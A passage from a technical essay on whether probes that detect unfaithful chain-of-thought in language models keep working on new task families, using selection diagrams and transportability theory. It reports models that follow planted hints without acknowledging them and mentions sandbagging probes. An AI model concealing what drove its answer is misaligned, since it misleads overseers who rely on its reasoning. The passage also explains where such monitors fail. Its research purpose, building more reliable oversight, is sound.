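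Joshi and colleagues argue that nothing ensures a method that works in practice will go on working. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail when the data change. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but for safety-critical uses they want to know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

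They make a similar reply to "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the running example, one such explanation is that the probe detects failed calculations.

This seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than drawing a causal graph for one of them, and Joshi and colleagues leave testing their framework's predictions in advance to future work. A developer who can label a few hundred commonsense traces may reasonably prefer to test the probe directly. A diagram is more useful when target labels are unavailable, or when the probe will be used on tasks that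 nobody has chosen yet. It can also help explain why a test failed.

### A diagram for the algebra probe

No published selection diagram seems to cover probes for unfaithful reasoning. The diagram below is new, made for the running example, and other researchers might draw it differently.

The first two variables are the question and its format, Q, and the hint, H. Each hint names one option and takes some form, such as an expert's remark. S points at Q because algebra and commonsense questions come from different sources. The developer chooses the hints, so S needs to point at H only if the two families get different forms of hint or a different spread of named options.

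The unaided answer, A, is the option that the model would choose without the hint. It depends on Q, and it determines whether the model could have reached the hinted option by itself. We can measure A by rerunning the question without the hint.

Early commitment, E, is the option, if any, that the model has settled on before it starts to write. It depends on the question and the hint, and also on A, because a model with a firm answer of its own is less likely to switch. The written reasoning, R, depends on the question, the hint, A and E. A model that can solve the problem writes a different derivation from one that can't, and a model that has already settled on an answer may write to justify it.

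The probe reads X, the activations at the last token of the reasoning. X depends on all the text up to that token and on E, which earlier activations carry forward. The final answer, F, depends on that text, E, and X.

H, A and F define the label, Y. A trace is unfaithful if the model gave the hinted answer and would not have given it without the hint. As long as the developer applies this definition in both families, S has no arrow into Y.

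Another node represents the developer's filter on which traces to keep. H, R and F all affect whether a trace is kept, so filtering can create correlations among them, as in the earlier collider example.

Whether S has an arrow into any variable other than Q depends on what Q stands for. If Q is the full text of the question, the weights are frozen and the model always chooses its most probable next token, then the prompt determines the model's reasoning, activations and everything else it does, whichever family the prompt came from. S therefore has no arrow into A, E, R, X or F. But formulas that combine source and target data need overlap, meaning that whatever occurs in the target must also occur with some probability in the source. Whole questions don't overlap, because no commonsense question appears word for word in the algebra set.

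The developer can restore overlap by letting Q be a summary of the question, such as its format and a difficulty rating, because both families contain hard five-option questions. But the wording and subject matter that the summary leaves out then become background factors. These probably have a different distribution in the target, and they affect several variables at once.

| Variable | Direct causes | Arrow from S if Q is the full text | Arrow from S if Q is a summary |
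|---|---|---|---|
| Question and format, Q | none | yes | yes |
| Hint, H | none | only if the hints differ | only if the hints differ |
| Unaided answer, A | Q | no | possibly |
| Early commitment, E | Q, H, A | no | possibly |
| Written reasoning, R | Q, H, A, E | no | possibly |
| Activations, X | Q, H, E, R | no | possibly |
| Final answer, F | Q, H, E, R, X | no | possibly |
| Label, Y | H, A, F | no | no |

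A good summary would capture enough of the question to make the arrows in the last column unnecessary, but would still fit questions from both families. Nobody knows whether difficulty and format capture enough.

### Why frozen weights don't settle the matter

A probe may not carry over to a new task family even if the model's weights stay the same. Fixed weights guarantee that the model maps text to activations in the same way in every family. But the probe predicts a label from activations, and the relationship between activations and labels can change from one family to another.

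To see why, write *q* for the full prompt, including the hint. The chance that a trace with activations *x* is unfaithful in the target is

P\*(y | x) = Σ_q P(y | x, q) P\*(q | x)

The first factor is the same in both task families because the prompt fixes the label. The second factor, the mix of prompts that could have produced these activations, can differ between the families.

Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears when the model hesitates, and that the hesitation has two sources. Some prompts lead to a failed calculation, and 90% of the resulting traces are unfaithful. Others offer two equally plausible options, and 30% of those traces are unfaithful. If failed calculations account for 80% of hesitant traces on algebra but only 10% on commonsense questions, a trace with this pattern has a 78% chance of being unfaithful on algebra and a 36% chance on commonsense. A probe calibrated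 on algebra would then overestimate the chance on commonsense. If the chance falls much more for some probe scores than for others, the probe can also rank traces in the wrong order.

This could not happen if the activations revealed everything about the prompt that bears on the label. They may not, because the probe reads only one layer at one token. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes reading one token at a time predicted the final answer on MMLU correctly at most 31.85% of the time on average, where guessing gives 25%. Probes that pooled the activations of all the tokens so far reached 87.98%. The gap may be smaller at a well-chosen token, since Cox and colleagues could often predict the answer with a linear probe at the last token before the reasoning.

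A second problem is that the label depends on A, the answer to a prompt without the hint, but the activations come from the run with the hint. Even if the activations held the entire text, they would give only indirect evidence of A, such as signs of a failed calculation.

Human annotation would change this part of the diagram. Annotators judge the written reasoning, so the label Y would depend on R and perhaps on whether the answer is correct, but not on A. It would no longer depend on a missing run. But annotators may be stricter about a skipped step in algebra than about one in an everyday argument, in which case S would need an arrow into Y.

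### Evidence for the arrows

Experiments give some support for the arrows into early commitment. Boppana and colleagues compared a probe that predicted the final answer from the activations with a second language model that predicted it from the reasoning so far. They measured the difference between the rates at which the two became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the text and the activations revealed the answer at about the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between tasks was much weaker.

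Both sets consist of four-option multiple-choice questions, so a summary that recorded only the format would leave a difference in early commitment unexplained, and S would need an arrow into E. Difficulty may explain much of this difference. On MMLU, the answer was readable earlier in the full-size DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models distilled from it, for which the same questions are harder. But the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so the trend with size was not smooth.

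Early commitment also seems to affect the writing. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times. The 215 traces had less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045). This fits an arrow from E to R, although an easy question could produce both the early answer and the smoother text.

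The hint also affects what the model writes. In Young's experiment, every hint named a wrong option, and how often models acknowledged the hint depended on its content. Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge of whether they had acknowledged it. A second method searched for key phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method | Unacknowledged per 1,000, main judge |
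|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% | 645 |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% | 461 |
| A metadata tag gives it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% | 301 |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% | 223 |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% | 206 |

Based on these figures, the developer's filter would keep about three times as many traces per 1,000 changed answers for the first hint as for the last, if it agreed with the main judge. This difference matters little for transfer if both families get the same hints in the same proportions. But if algebra comes with metadata tags and commonsense with expert remarks, S points at H, and the filter removes a different share of traces in each family.

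The same hint can also work very differently on different models. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time but the professor's opinion only 24.2%, while the overall rates for these two hints were much closer. A diagram defended for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### When the model itself changes

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, breaks the assumption that the weights are frozen. The same text can now produce different activations, so S needs an arrow into X, even if Q is the full text. The new weights also determine what the model would answer unaided, when it commits and what it writes, so S needs arrows into A, E, R and F as well. A developer who fine-tunes Llama after training the probe therefore faces a transfer problem even on the original algebra questions. Compressing the weights to save memory has the same effect in principle,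 though perhaps a smaller one. A new system prompt, by contrast, belongs in Q because it is part of the text.

Several of these changes can happen together. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier measurement. Young suggests three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model behind the online service, and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgment. In a selection diagram for the two studies, S would point at the hint, everything the model computes, and the label. The two percentages alone aren't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

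## Deriving what carries over from the diagram

A selection diagram for algebra and commonsense questions shows where the two families may differ. The developer still has to work out which probabilities must be the same in both and whether those are the ones the probe needs. To do this, the developer only has to apply the d-separation rule to the selection node S.

### S-admissibility

Take any two sets of variables from the diagram, A and Z. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call A S-admissible given Z if Z d-separates A from S. S stands for the task family, so among traces with the same Z, the family then makes no difference to A:

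P\*(a | z) = P(a | z)

If some path between S and A stays open, the two sides may differ. They could still agree by chance, but the diagram gives no reason to expect it.

The developer can ask whether the probability of the label given the activations carries over to the new task, or whether the distribution of the activations given the label does, and often only one of them does.

Other papers use the term a little differently. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the conditioning set Z. Pearl and Bareinboim's original theorem, which *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) restates, is about causal effects. The effect of X on Y at a given Z carries over if Z separates Y from S in a copy of the diagram without the arrows into X. A probe predicts without intervening, so all the arrows stay in the diagram here.

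### When only the inputs differ

Covariate shift has the diagram S → X → Y, where X is the full vector of activations and Y is the label. Conditioning on X blocks the path from S to Y, so X is S-admissible. This means that a trace with given activations is as likely to be unfaithful on commonsense questions as on algebra. A probe that assigned every activation vector its true probability of unfaithfulness would therefore stay calibrated on commonsense questions.

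Real probes reduce X to a single score, *s*. The score is another effect of X, and knowing an effect of X doesn't block a path that runs through X. The chance of the label given the score may therefore change even though the chance given the activations does not.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show this with a score that counts how many yes/no features are present. Two features are enough to see the problem. A trace scores 1 if it has the feature pair (1,0) or the pair (0,1). Suppose that in every task family, 80% of traces with (1,0) are unfaithful and 20% of traces with (0,1) are. If *m* is the share of (1,0) among the traces that score 1, then

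P\*(unfaithful | s = 1) = 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m)

A score of 1 means a 74% chance of unfaithfulness on algebra, where the mix is 90 to 10, and a 26% chance on commonsense, where the mix is 10 to 90. If nobody knows the commonsense mix, the chance there could be anything between 20% and 80%, and no amount of algebra data narrows this range. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove more generally that, for any number of features, every value between the lowest and the highest risk belongs to some target that fits both the diagram and the source data.

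The ranking can also get worse. Suppose that half of the traces in each family score 0, with a 50% chance of unfaithfulness, and the other half score 1. The AUROC is then 0.63 on algebra but 0.37 on commonsense, where a score of 1 means a lower risk than a score of 0.

All of this happens because traces with the same score have different risks. A score that gave (1,0) and (0,1) different values would avoid the problem. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that a weighted sum with random weights almost surely gives every combination of yes/no features its own score. The exact score then determines all the features, so the chance given the score carries over. But this is unlikely to help a developer whose probe reads 4,096 numbers. Even 20 yes/no features have over a million combinations, so most exact scores would never occur in the training data. The developer would have to group similar scores,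 which would again mix traces with different risks.

This may not be visible in the source data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that a representation can suit the source better than the target, and that the error from the lost information is unobservable. Suppose 99% of the algebra traces that score 1 have the pair (1,0). Their overall risk is then 79.4%, so on algebra the score is almost as good as the features, and testing the probe on held-out algebra traces wouldn't reveal the problem. If the commonsense traces that score 1 are an even mix of the two pairs, their risk is 50%, although the features would still separate traces with an 80% risk from those with a 20% risk.

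### When only the frequency of the label differs

Label shift has the diagram S → Y → X. Conditioning on the label Y blocks the path from S to X, so the activations are S-admissible given the label, and so is any score computed from them. Recall, the false-positive rate and the AUROC depend only on how scores are distributed within each class, so they carry over for every probe.

Precision doesn't. If π is the share of unfaithful traces,

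precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

A probe with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 84% when 40% of traces are unfaithful, and 14% when 2% are.

Large differences in frequency also occur in real data. By Angdembay and colleagues' count of the public release of *FaithCoT-Bench*, annotators judged as unfaithful 233 of the 514 traces with wrong answers (45%), but only 107 of the 789 with right answers (14%). Shen and colleagues' counts in the original paper give 52% and 23%. The table uses the same recall and false-positive rate for the invented frequencies and for those of the public release.

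| Share of unfaithful traces | Unfaithful traces flagged per 1,000 | Faithful traces flagged per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (invented) | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| 2% (invented) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 45% (wrong answers) | 360 | 55 | 87% |
| 14% (right answers) | 112 | 86 | 57% |

The repair is easy if the new frequency of unfaithfulness is known, and unlabelled target traces can help to estimate it. If the probe is a logistic regression that was well calibrated on the source, the developer adds the same constant to every score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of unfaithfulness to the old odds. If the frequency falls from 40% to 2%, this means subtracting about 3.5 from each score. A trace that used to score 0, meaning a 50% chance of unfaithfulness, is now given a 3% chance.

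The assumption that *only* the frequency of unfaithful traces differs between tasks is much harder to believe. Under label shift, unfaithful commonsense traces would have the same distribution of activations as unfaithful algebra traces, but the algebra traces are full of equations. The threshold claim requires only that the probe's scores have the same distribution within each class, which could be true if its weights happen to be insensitive to subject matter. But that would be a property of one fitted probe, and we can't derive it from a diagram that shows the activations as a single node.

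### When the mechanism behind a feature differs

Suppose the probe detects only skipped steps. On algebra, a model that works backwards from a hinted option often skips a step. Say 80% of unfaithful traces and 20% of faithful ones skip steps, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.80. On commonsense questions, a model that knows a fact may answer directly, so faithful traces skip steps more often. If 20% of unfaithful and 60% of faithful commonsense traces skip steps, the AUROC falls to 0.30.

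If Z is the feature, the diagram is Y → Z ← S. The distribution of Z given the label doesn't carry over, because S points directly to Z. The probability of the label given Z doesn't carry over either, because Z is a collider and conditioning on it opens the path between S and Y. The overall frequency of unfaithful traces does carry over in this diagram, but it gives no information about the probe's performance. The probe's AUROC on commonsense questions could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever it was on algebra. The developer needs a probe that doesn't use the feature, or a second source in which the feature arises as it does on commonsense questions.

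Formatting can act this way. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a test in which frozen linear probes, applied to new text with numbered sentences, succeeded 20.6% to 28.9% of the time in random networks. On the same text without the numbers, their success rate fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and changed every token's position, so the numbering itself may not explain the drop. As with sandbagging, the refit claim may still hold.

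### What follows for the algebra probe

In the diagram for the algebra probe, S points only at Q if Q stands for the question's full text and both families use the same hints. One path runs from S to the label through the unaided answer, S → Q → A → Y. The activations aren't on this path, so knowing them doesn't block it, and even the probability of the label given the full activations may change. Another path, S → Q → R → X, stays open when the label is known, so recall and the AUROC may change too. The diagram therefore doesn't support the calibration, ranking or threshold claims for the frozen probe.

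It does support something weaker. Every path out of S goes through Q, so among traces with the same question and the same score, the task family makes no difference to the label. The earlier formula for the mix of prompts therefore also works with the score in place of the activations:

P\*(y | s) = Σ_q P(y | s, q) P\*(q | s)

The first factor comes from labelled algebra traces. The second requires only the questions and scores from unlabelled commonsense traces. The two tasks don't share questions, so in practice *q* has to be a summary of the question, such as whether it is hard. Suppose that 80% of high-scoring algebra traces on hard questions are unfaithful, compared with 40% on easy ones. If three quarters of the high-scoring algebra traces come from hard questions, a high-scoring algebra trace has a 70% chance of being unfaithful. The same rates give a 50% chance for commonsense if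 only a quarter of its high-scoring traces come from hard questions.

How well the formula works depends on the summary, and it is not obvious what the summary should include. Mehrotra and colleagues studied a similar choice for treatment effects by simulating 5,000 datasets in each of three settings. Every S-admissible adjustment set gave unbiased estimates, but adding a variable that differed between the populations without affecting the outcome made the estimates noisier. Including every cause of the outcome gave the most accurate estimates. They conclude that researchers should look first for causes of the outcome, rather than for whatever most visibly distinguishes the two populations.

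For the algebra probe, this advice would favour difficulty over, say, the presence of equations, but it probably doesn't apply in full. Mehrotra and colleagues condition on variables that the treatment doesn't affect, whereas the developer conditions on a score that depends on everything in the trace. Equations might not affect whether the model follows a hint, yet raise the score of every trace that contains them. The same score would then mean different things with and without equations, so the summary would have to include their presence.

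### Transportable representations

Two sources together can sometimes supply an answer that one can't supply alone. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim work this out for any function of the features, which they call a representation, R = φ(X). A probe's score is a representation, and so is the score paired with the question's difficulty. They call a representation transportable if the diagram, the source data and the formula for φ together uniquely determine P\*(y | r), without any data from the target, labelled or not.

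To decide whether this is so, they first ask what a value *r* reveals about each feature:

- A feature is determined if *r* always fixes its value.
- It is constrained if *r* doesn't fix it but can at least rule out some values.
- It is free if *r* places no restriction on it.

For four yes/no features, the representation (x₁, x₂ + x₃) determines the first, constrains the second and third, and leaves the fourth free. A sum of 0 means that the second and third are both absent, and a sum of 2 means that both are present, but a sum of 1 leaves two possibilities.

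In other cases it takes some algebra to see which features are which. One of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's examples has three numbers that each depend on all four features:

R₁ = X₁X₂X₃/X₄, R₂ = X₁X₂/(X₃X₄), R₃ = X₂X₃/(X₁X₄)

Dividing R₁ by R₃ gives X₁², and dividing R₁ by R₂ gives X₃². Because all the features are positive, this determines X₁ and X₃. The product R₂R₃ gives only the ratio of X₂ to X₄, so those two are constrained but not individually determined.

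The next step is to add a node to the selection diagram for whatever *r* reveals about the constrained features, such as the sum x₂ + x₃ or the ratio X₂/X₄. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim write this node R̄. Arrows run into it from the constrained features, and S doesn't point at it, because the same arithmetic produces it in every family. The result is the augmented selection diagram. Writing *z* for the values of the determined features, their Theorem 1 states that

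P\*(y | r) = P\*(y | z, r̄)

and that φ is transportable if the right-hand side is transportable in the augmented diagram. The right-hand side contains only ordinary variables, so an existing algorithm can search for a formula that expresses it through the source distributions.

Suppose the developer wants to know what a high score means on a hard commonsense question with an expert's hint, and has two labelled sources, science questions and general-knowledge questions. The science questions come with the same hints, and the developer believes that hard ones lead to unfaithful traces as often as hard commonsense questions do. But the science questions ask for answers in a different format, so their scores aren't comparable with commonsense scores. The general-knowledge questions use the same answer format as the commonsense questions but a different form of hint. Unfaithful traces occur at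 a different rate on them than on commonsense questions, but the developer believes that for hard questions, the scores within each class, faithful or unfaithful, are distributed as they are on commonsense questions.

In the diagram, the selection node for the science questions points only at the activations, so the label is S-admissible given difficulty. The selection node for the general-knowledge questions points only at the label, so the score is S-admissible given difficulty and the label. With P¹ for science and P² for general knowledge, Bayes' rule gives

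P\*(y | z, r̄) = P¹(y | z) P²(r̄ | y, z) / Σ_y′ P¹(y′ | z) P²(r̄ | y′, z)

If 30% of the traces on hard science questions are unfaithful, and a high score occurs in 80% of unfaithful and 20% of faithful traces on hard general-knowledge questions, the chance is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

The denominator sums over both values of the label. The preprint of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's paper omits it in the corresponding example. Without it, the result would be 0.24, the chance that a trace on a hard question is both unfaithful and high-scoring.

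Pooling the two sources and fitting one probe wouldn't give this answer. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared three methods on simulated data from the example with ratios. A classifier fitted to the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing, and more data didn't help. A classifier that used only X₁ did better. X₁ is a cause of the label, and the relationship between the two was the same everywhere. With enough data, the classifier built from the derived formula clearly beat both, although it also used features that don't cause the label.

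Applying this result to a probe takes knowledge that developers rarely have. The developer has to draw a causal diagram over the features, and nobody knows the graph that connects 4,096 activations. The developer can treat the activations as a single node and add a few named variables such as difficulty, as in the example above, but the conclusion then depends entirely on the developer's beliefs about the two sources. A second theorem in the same paper covers the case where nobody can draw the diagram. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also work with exact probability distributions and don't address the problems of small samples.

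### Do activations from different tasks overlap?

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's theory assumes overlap, which means that every combination of feature values has nonzero probability in every family, and every value of the representation occurs in every source. This assumption is needed because even if S-admissibility guarantees that P\*(y | x) equals P(y | x), we cannot estimate P(y | x) from the algebra data if activations like *x* never occur on algebra.

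Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found signs that overlap is poor. They trained probes on seven datasets and three models to detect whether a model's answer was correct. When they plotted the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B in two dimensions using t-SNE, most datasets formed separate clusters. Biology and mathematics stood apart, while three sets of factual questions partly mixed. A trace's position depended more on its dataset than on whether the answer was correct. t-SNE tends to preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot suggests poor overlap but doesn't measure it.

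A more direct test, which needs no labels for unfaithfulness, is to train a second classifier to tell from the activations whether a trace comes from algebra or commonsense. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines strict overlap for treated and untreated groups, but the definition also applies to two task families. Strict overlap requires that, in an equal mixture of traces from both families, the chance that a trace with given activations comes from commonsense lies between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. The paper proves that no classifier's accuracy can then exceed 1 − η. If the developer's classifier is right 99% of the time, η can be at most 0.01.

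The developer needs only half of this condition, because algebra activations that never occur on commonsense do no harm. With 99% accuracy, η can then be at most about 0.02, so some activations are at least 50 times as common on commonsense as on algebra. Each labelled algebra trace in that region would have to represent at least 50 commonsense traces.

A classifier can easily reach high accuracy with so many activations. Suppose the values are normally distributed and the two families differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent directions. A classifier that uses one direction is right 52% of the time, but one that uses all of them is right 99.9% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues derive a general limit on such differences. For η = 0.1 and 4,096 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, the average difference can't exceed about 0.04 standard deviations. Real activations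 are correlated, which loosens the limit, perhaps by a lot.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a dilemma that the developer also faces. Adjusting for more variables makes it more plausible that researchers have left out nothing important, but less likely that the groups overlap. For a probe, the full activations are the best candidate for making the label S-admissible, but they may hardly overlap between the families. The score almost certainly overlaps, but as the two-feature example showed, the chance of the label given the score may change.

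A compromise would be to keep only a few directions that both families cover. Yoo and Skapars selected about 14 directions for sandbagging, so a small number may be enough. But the developer would have to argue that the discarded directions don't matter on commonsense tasks, which the algebra data alone can't show.

### Where a linear probe extrapolates

A linear probe uses the same weighted sum to score any activations, including ones unlike any in its training data. Whether the score is still meaningful for those activations depends on an assumption about the shape of the relationship between activations and unfaithfulness. A selection diagram doesn't include such an assumption, because its arrows show only which variables affect which.

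Extrapolation can work well if the assumption is right. In the simulation by Mehrotra and colleagues, the variable that modified the treatment's effect averaged 4 in the source and 1 in the target. In one setting, the variable varied so little within each population that overlap was poor. The estimates were still unbiased because both the true effect and the fitted model were linear.

A probe can fail to carry over even when the relationship is truly linear, if the target varies in a direction in which the source doesn't. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of unfaithfulness is 2x₁ + cx₂ in both families, but x₂ is always 0 on algebra. Every value of *c* fits the algebra data equally well, so the penalty on large weights sets the weight of x₂ to 0. For a commonsense trace with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the probe gives an 88% chance of unfaithfulness. If *c* is actually −1, the true chance is 27%.

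In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) apply causal theory to frozen representations, such as a language model's activations. They split the probability of a label into two parts. The first infers a hidden cause from the input, and may work differently in each family. The second predicts the label from the input and the hidden cause, and is the same in every family. In the earlier example, the hidden cause was the mix of prompts behind a hesitant trace. They openly assume linearity, meaning that both parts are simple functions of weighted sums of the representation. Much research suggests that neural networks represent many concepts as directions, which they say motivates this "parametric working assumption" but doesn't imply it.

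Instead of ordinary overlap, they require a certain linear transformation of the source representations to cover the same region as the target's. They can check this between two sources but have to assume it for the target, because their setting has no target data. A developer with unlabelled commonsense traces could check at least part of this assumption.

In experiments on related labels, linear probes sometimes extrapolate well but often don't. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect when a model makes up false statements. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 in other areas. In the experiments by Azizian and colleagues, probes for correct answers carried over among the three sets of factual questions but mostly failed between these and the biology or mathematics sets. Poor overlap would produce this pattern,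 but the factual sets probably also share more of the mechanisms behind right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Whether a probe carries over also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. For Llama, the probes beat always guessing the more common class by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. For Gemma and Qwen, the probes lost their advantage on the other datasets, where on average they did worse than always guessing the more common class. The datasets were the same for all three models, so the questions alone can't explain the difference.

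At the other extreme, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to recognise which reasoning operation a passage performs. Without retraining, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.948 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This may be because the text shows which operation is being performed, in much the same words whatever the subject, whereas an unfaithful trace may contain no wording that marks it as unfaithful.

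## Using several task families when the diagram is unknown

A developer who can't say which mechanisms differ between algebra and commonsense questions may still have labelled traces from several task families, such as algebra, science and general knowledge. Differences among these families give some idea of what can change in a new one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used a diagram to define transportable representations, but they also worked out what the source data alone can support. In that case, they replace the diagram with two assumptions.

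### Two assumptions in place of a diagram

Write Δᵢⱼ for the set of variables whose mechanisms may differ between families *i* and *j*, with an asterisk for the target. The stability assumption (their name for it is causal mechanistic stability) is that all families share one causal graph and that, for every variable V,

V ∉ Δᵢⱼ for all sources i, j ⟹ V ∉ Δ\*ₖ for every source k

In words, a mechanism that is the same in all the sources is also the same in the target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim imagine training a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer, then using it in autumn. If people switched on the lamp by the same rule in spring and summer, they will follow it in autumn too. The room may still be darker, because the rule's input, sunlight, has changed. But if the rule differed between spring and summer, it could take any form in autumn.

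The faithfulness assumption (r-faithfulness) is that an equality in the source data is no coincidence. Let R be a representation, such as the probe's score, and let Sᵢⱼ be the selection node for sources *i* and *j*. Then

Pⁱ(y | r) = Pʲ(y | r) for all r ⟹ Sᵢⱼ is d-separated from Y given Z and R̄

As before, Z stands for the features that *r* determines and R̄ for what *r* reveals about the constrained ones. The developer has to believe that the augmented diagram explains the equality, but doesn't have to draw it. The assumption would fail if, for example, harder questions made high-scoring science traces ten percentage points more likely to be unfaithful than algebra traces, while a weaker hint made them ten points less likely. These effects would cancel, so the two families would agree by accident, but a target with only one of the differences would not agree with them.

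### When agreement is enough

Under both assumptions, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 states that P\*(y | r) can be computed from the T sources if and only if

P¹(y | r) = P²(y | r) = … = Pᵀ(y | r) for every r

The target then has the same curve as the sources.

Agreement among the sources is enough because the alternative leads to a contradiction. If the sources agreed but the target differed from them, an open path would connect the target's selection node to the label, entering the graph at a variable whose mechanism differs between the target and a source. By stability, that mechanism would also differ between two of the sources, so the same path would be open between those two. By faithfulness, their curves would then differ, which contradicts the assumption that the sources agree.

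Agreement among the sources is also necessary, because the stability assumption allows the target to be identical to any one of them. If a high score means an 80% chance of unfaithfulness on algebra and a 50% chance on science, the target could match either, and we can't tell which from the data.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim regard this as a limitation. Given economic data from the United States and China, few people would expect India's economy to be identical to either, but the stability assumption can't represent that expectation or a partial resemblance. The earlier calculation that combined science and general-knowledge questions required knowing how each source resembled the target. Without that knowledge, the disagreement between the two sources would be a reason to reject the score.

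### Testing whether the curves agree

For a frozen probe, the theorem suggests a simple procedure:

1. Score labelled traces from each source family that played no part in training the probe.
2. Group the traces by score and plot the share of unfaithful ones in each group, with one curve per family.
3. Test whether the curves differ by more than sampling error.
4. If they differ, discard or refit the probe. If they agree, use the common curve for the target.

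The table gives an invented example with 200 traces in each cell.

| Score | Algebra | Science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Middle | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| High | 80% | 77% | 82% |

In the middle group, the standard error of a difference between two families is about 5 points. Algebra and science differ by much less than that, but general knowledge is 22 points above algebra, so the probe fails. All three families agree on the high scores, but the theorem does not justify continuing to use them, since the mechanism that altered the middle scores could alter the high ones in another family.

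Small samples make the test too easy to pass. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%, the developer needs nearly 400 traces per cell. With fewer traces, reporting the largest difference consistent with the data is more informative than reporting that the test found no difference.

A developer who only needs a yes/no flag can run a coarser test, because the flag is itself a representation with two values, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out. For each family, the developer measures the share of flagged traces that are faithful and the share of unflagged traces that are unfaithful, then compares these shares across families. Comparing overall error rates would be a mistake, because they also depend on how common each feature is. In one of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's examples, the label depends on a single feature in the same way in two families, and always guessing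 "yes" is the best strategy in both. The guess is wrong 10% of the time when the feature is present and 40% when it is absent. If the feature is present in 90% of cases in one family and 10% in the other, the error rates are 13% and 37%.

Passing the test supports the calibration claim, but the claim in the running example was about ranking. Unlabelled commonsense traces can fill this gap because they show how scores are distributed in the target. That distribution and the common curve together determine the recall, the false-positive rate and the AUROC. In the earlier invented target B, where most traces scored in the middle, the AUROC can be calculated this way without labelling any of the target's traces.

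Conversely, under label shift, the curves disagree even though the ranking carries over, so the developer should also compare the distribution of scores within each class. Theorem 2 doesn't cover that comparison, but a similar argument should work with a matching faithfulness assumption.

### Refitting a probe for invariance

A developer can train for agreement instead of testing for it afterwards. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by green pastures. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue. The common practice of shuffling the two sets together destroys this information.

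They give a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment (their word for a domain) and 20 in another, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best linear prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments.

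Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Among such representations it picks the one with the smallest total loss. This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version that fits a score *s* by minimising

Σₑ [Lₑ(s) + λ (dLₑ(w·s)/dw at w = 1)²]

Lₑ is the average loss in family *e*. The derivative is zero when rescaling all the scores by a common factor would not reduce the loss in that family. A larger λ puts more weight on this condition.

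The condition is too weak. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, tested it on a problem with two yes/no features. One feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every family, while the other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in two training families but only 10% in a new one.

| Predictor | Squared loss in the training families | Squared loss in the new family |
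|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM with unlimited λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Best use of the stable feature alone | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |

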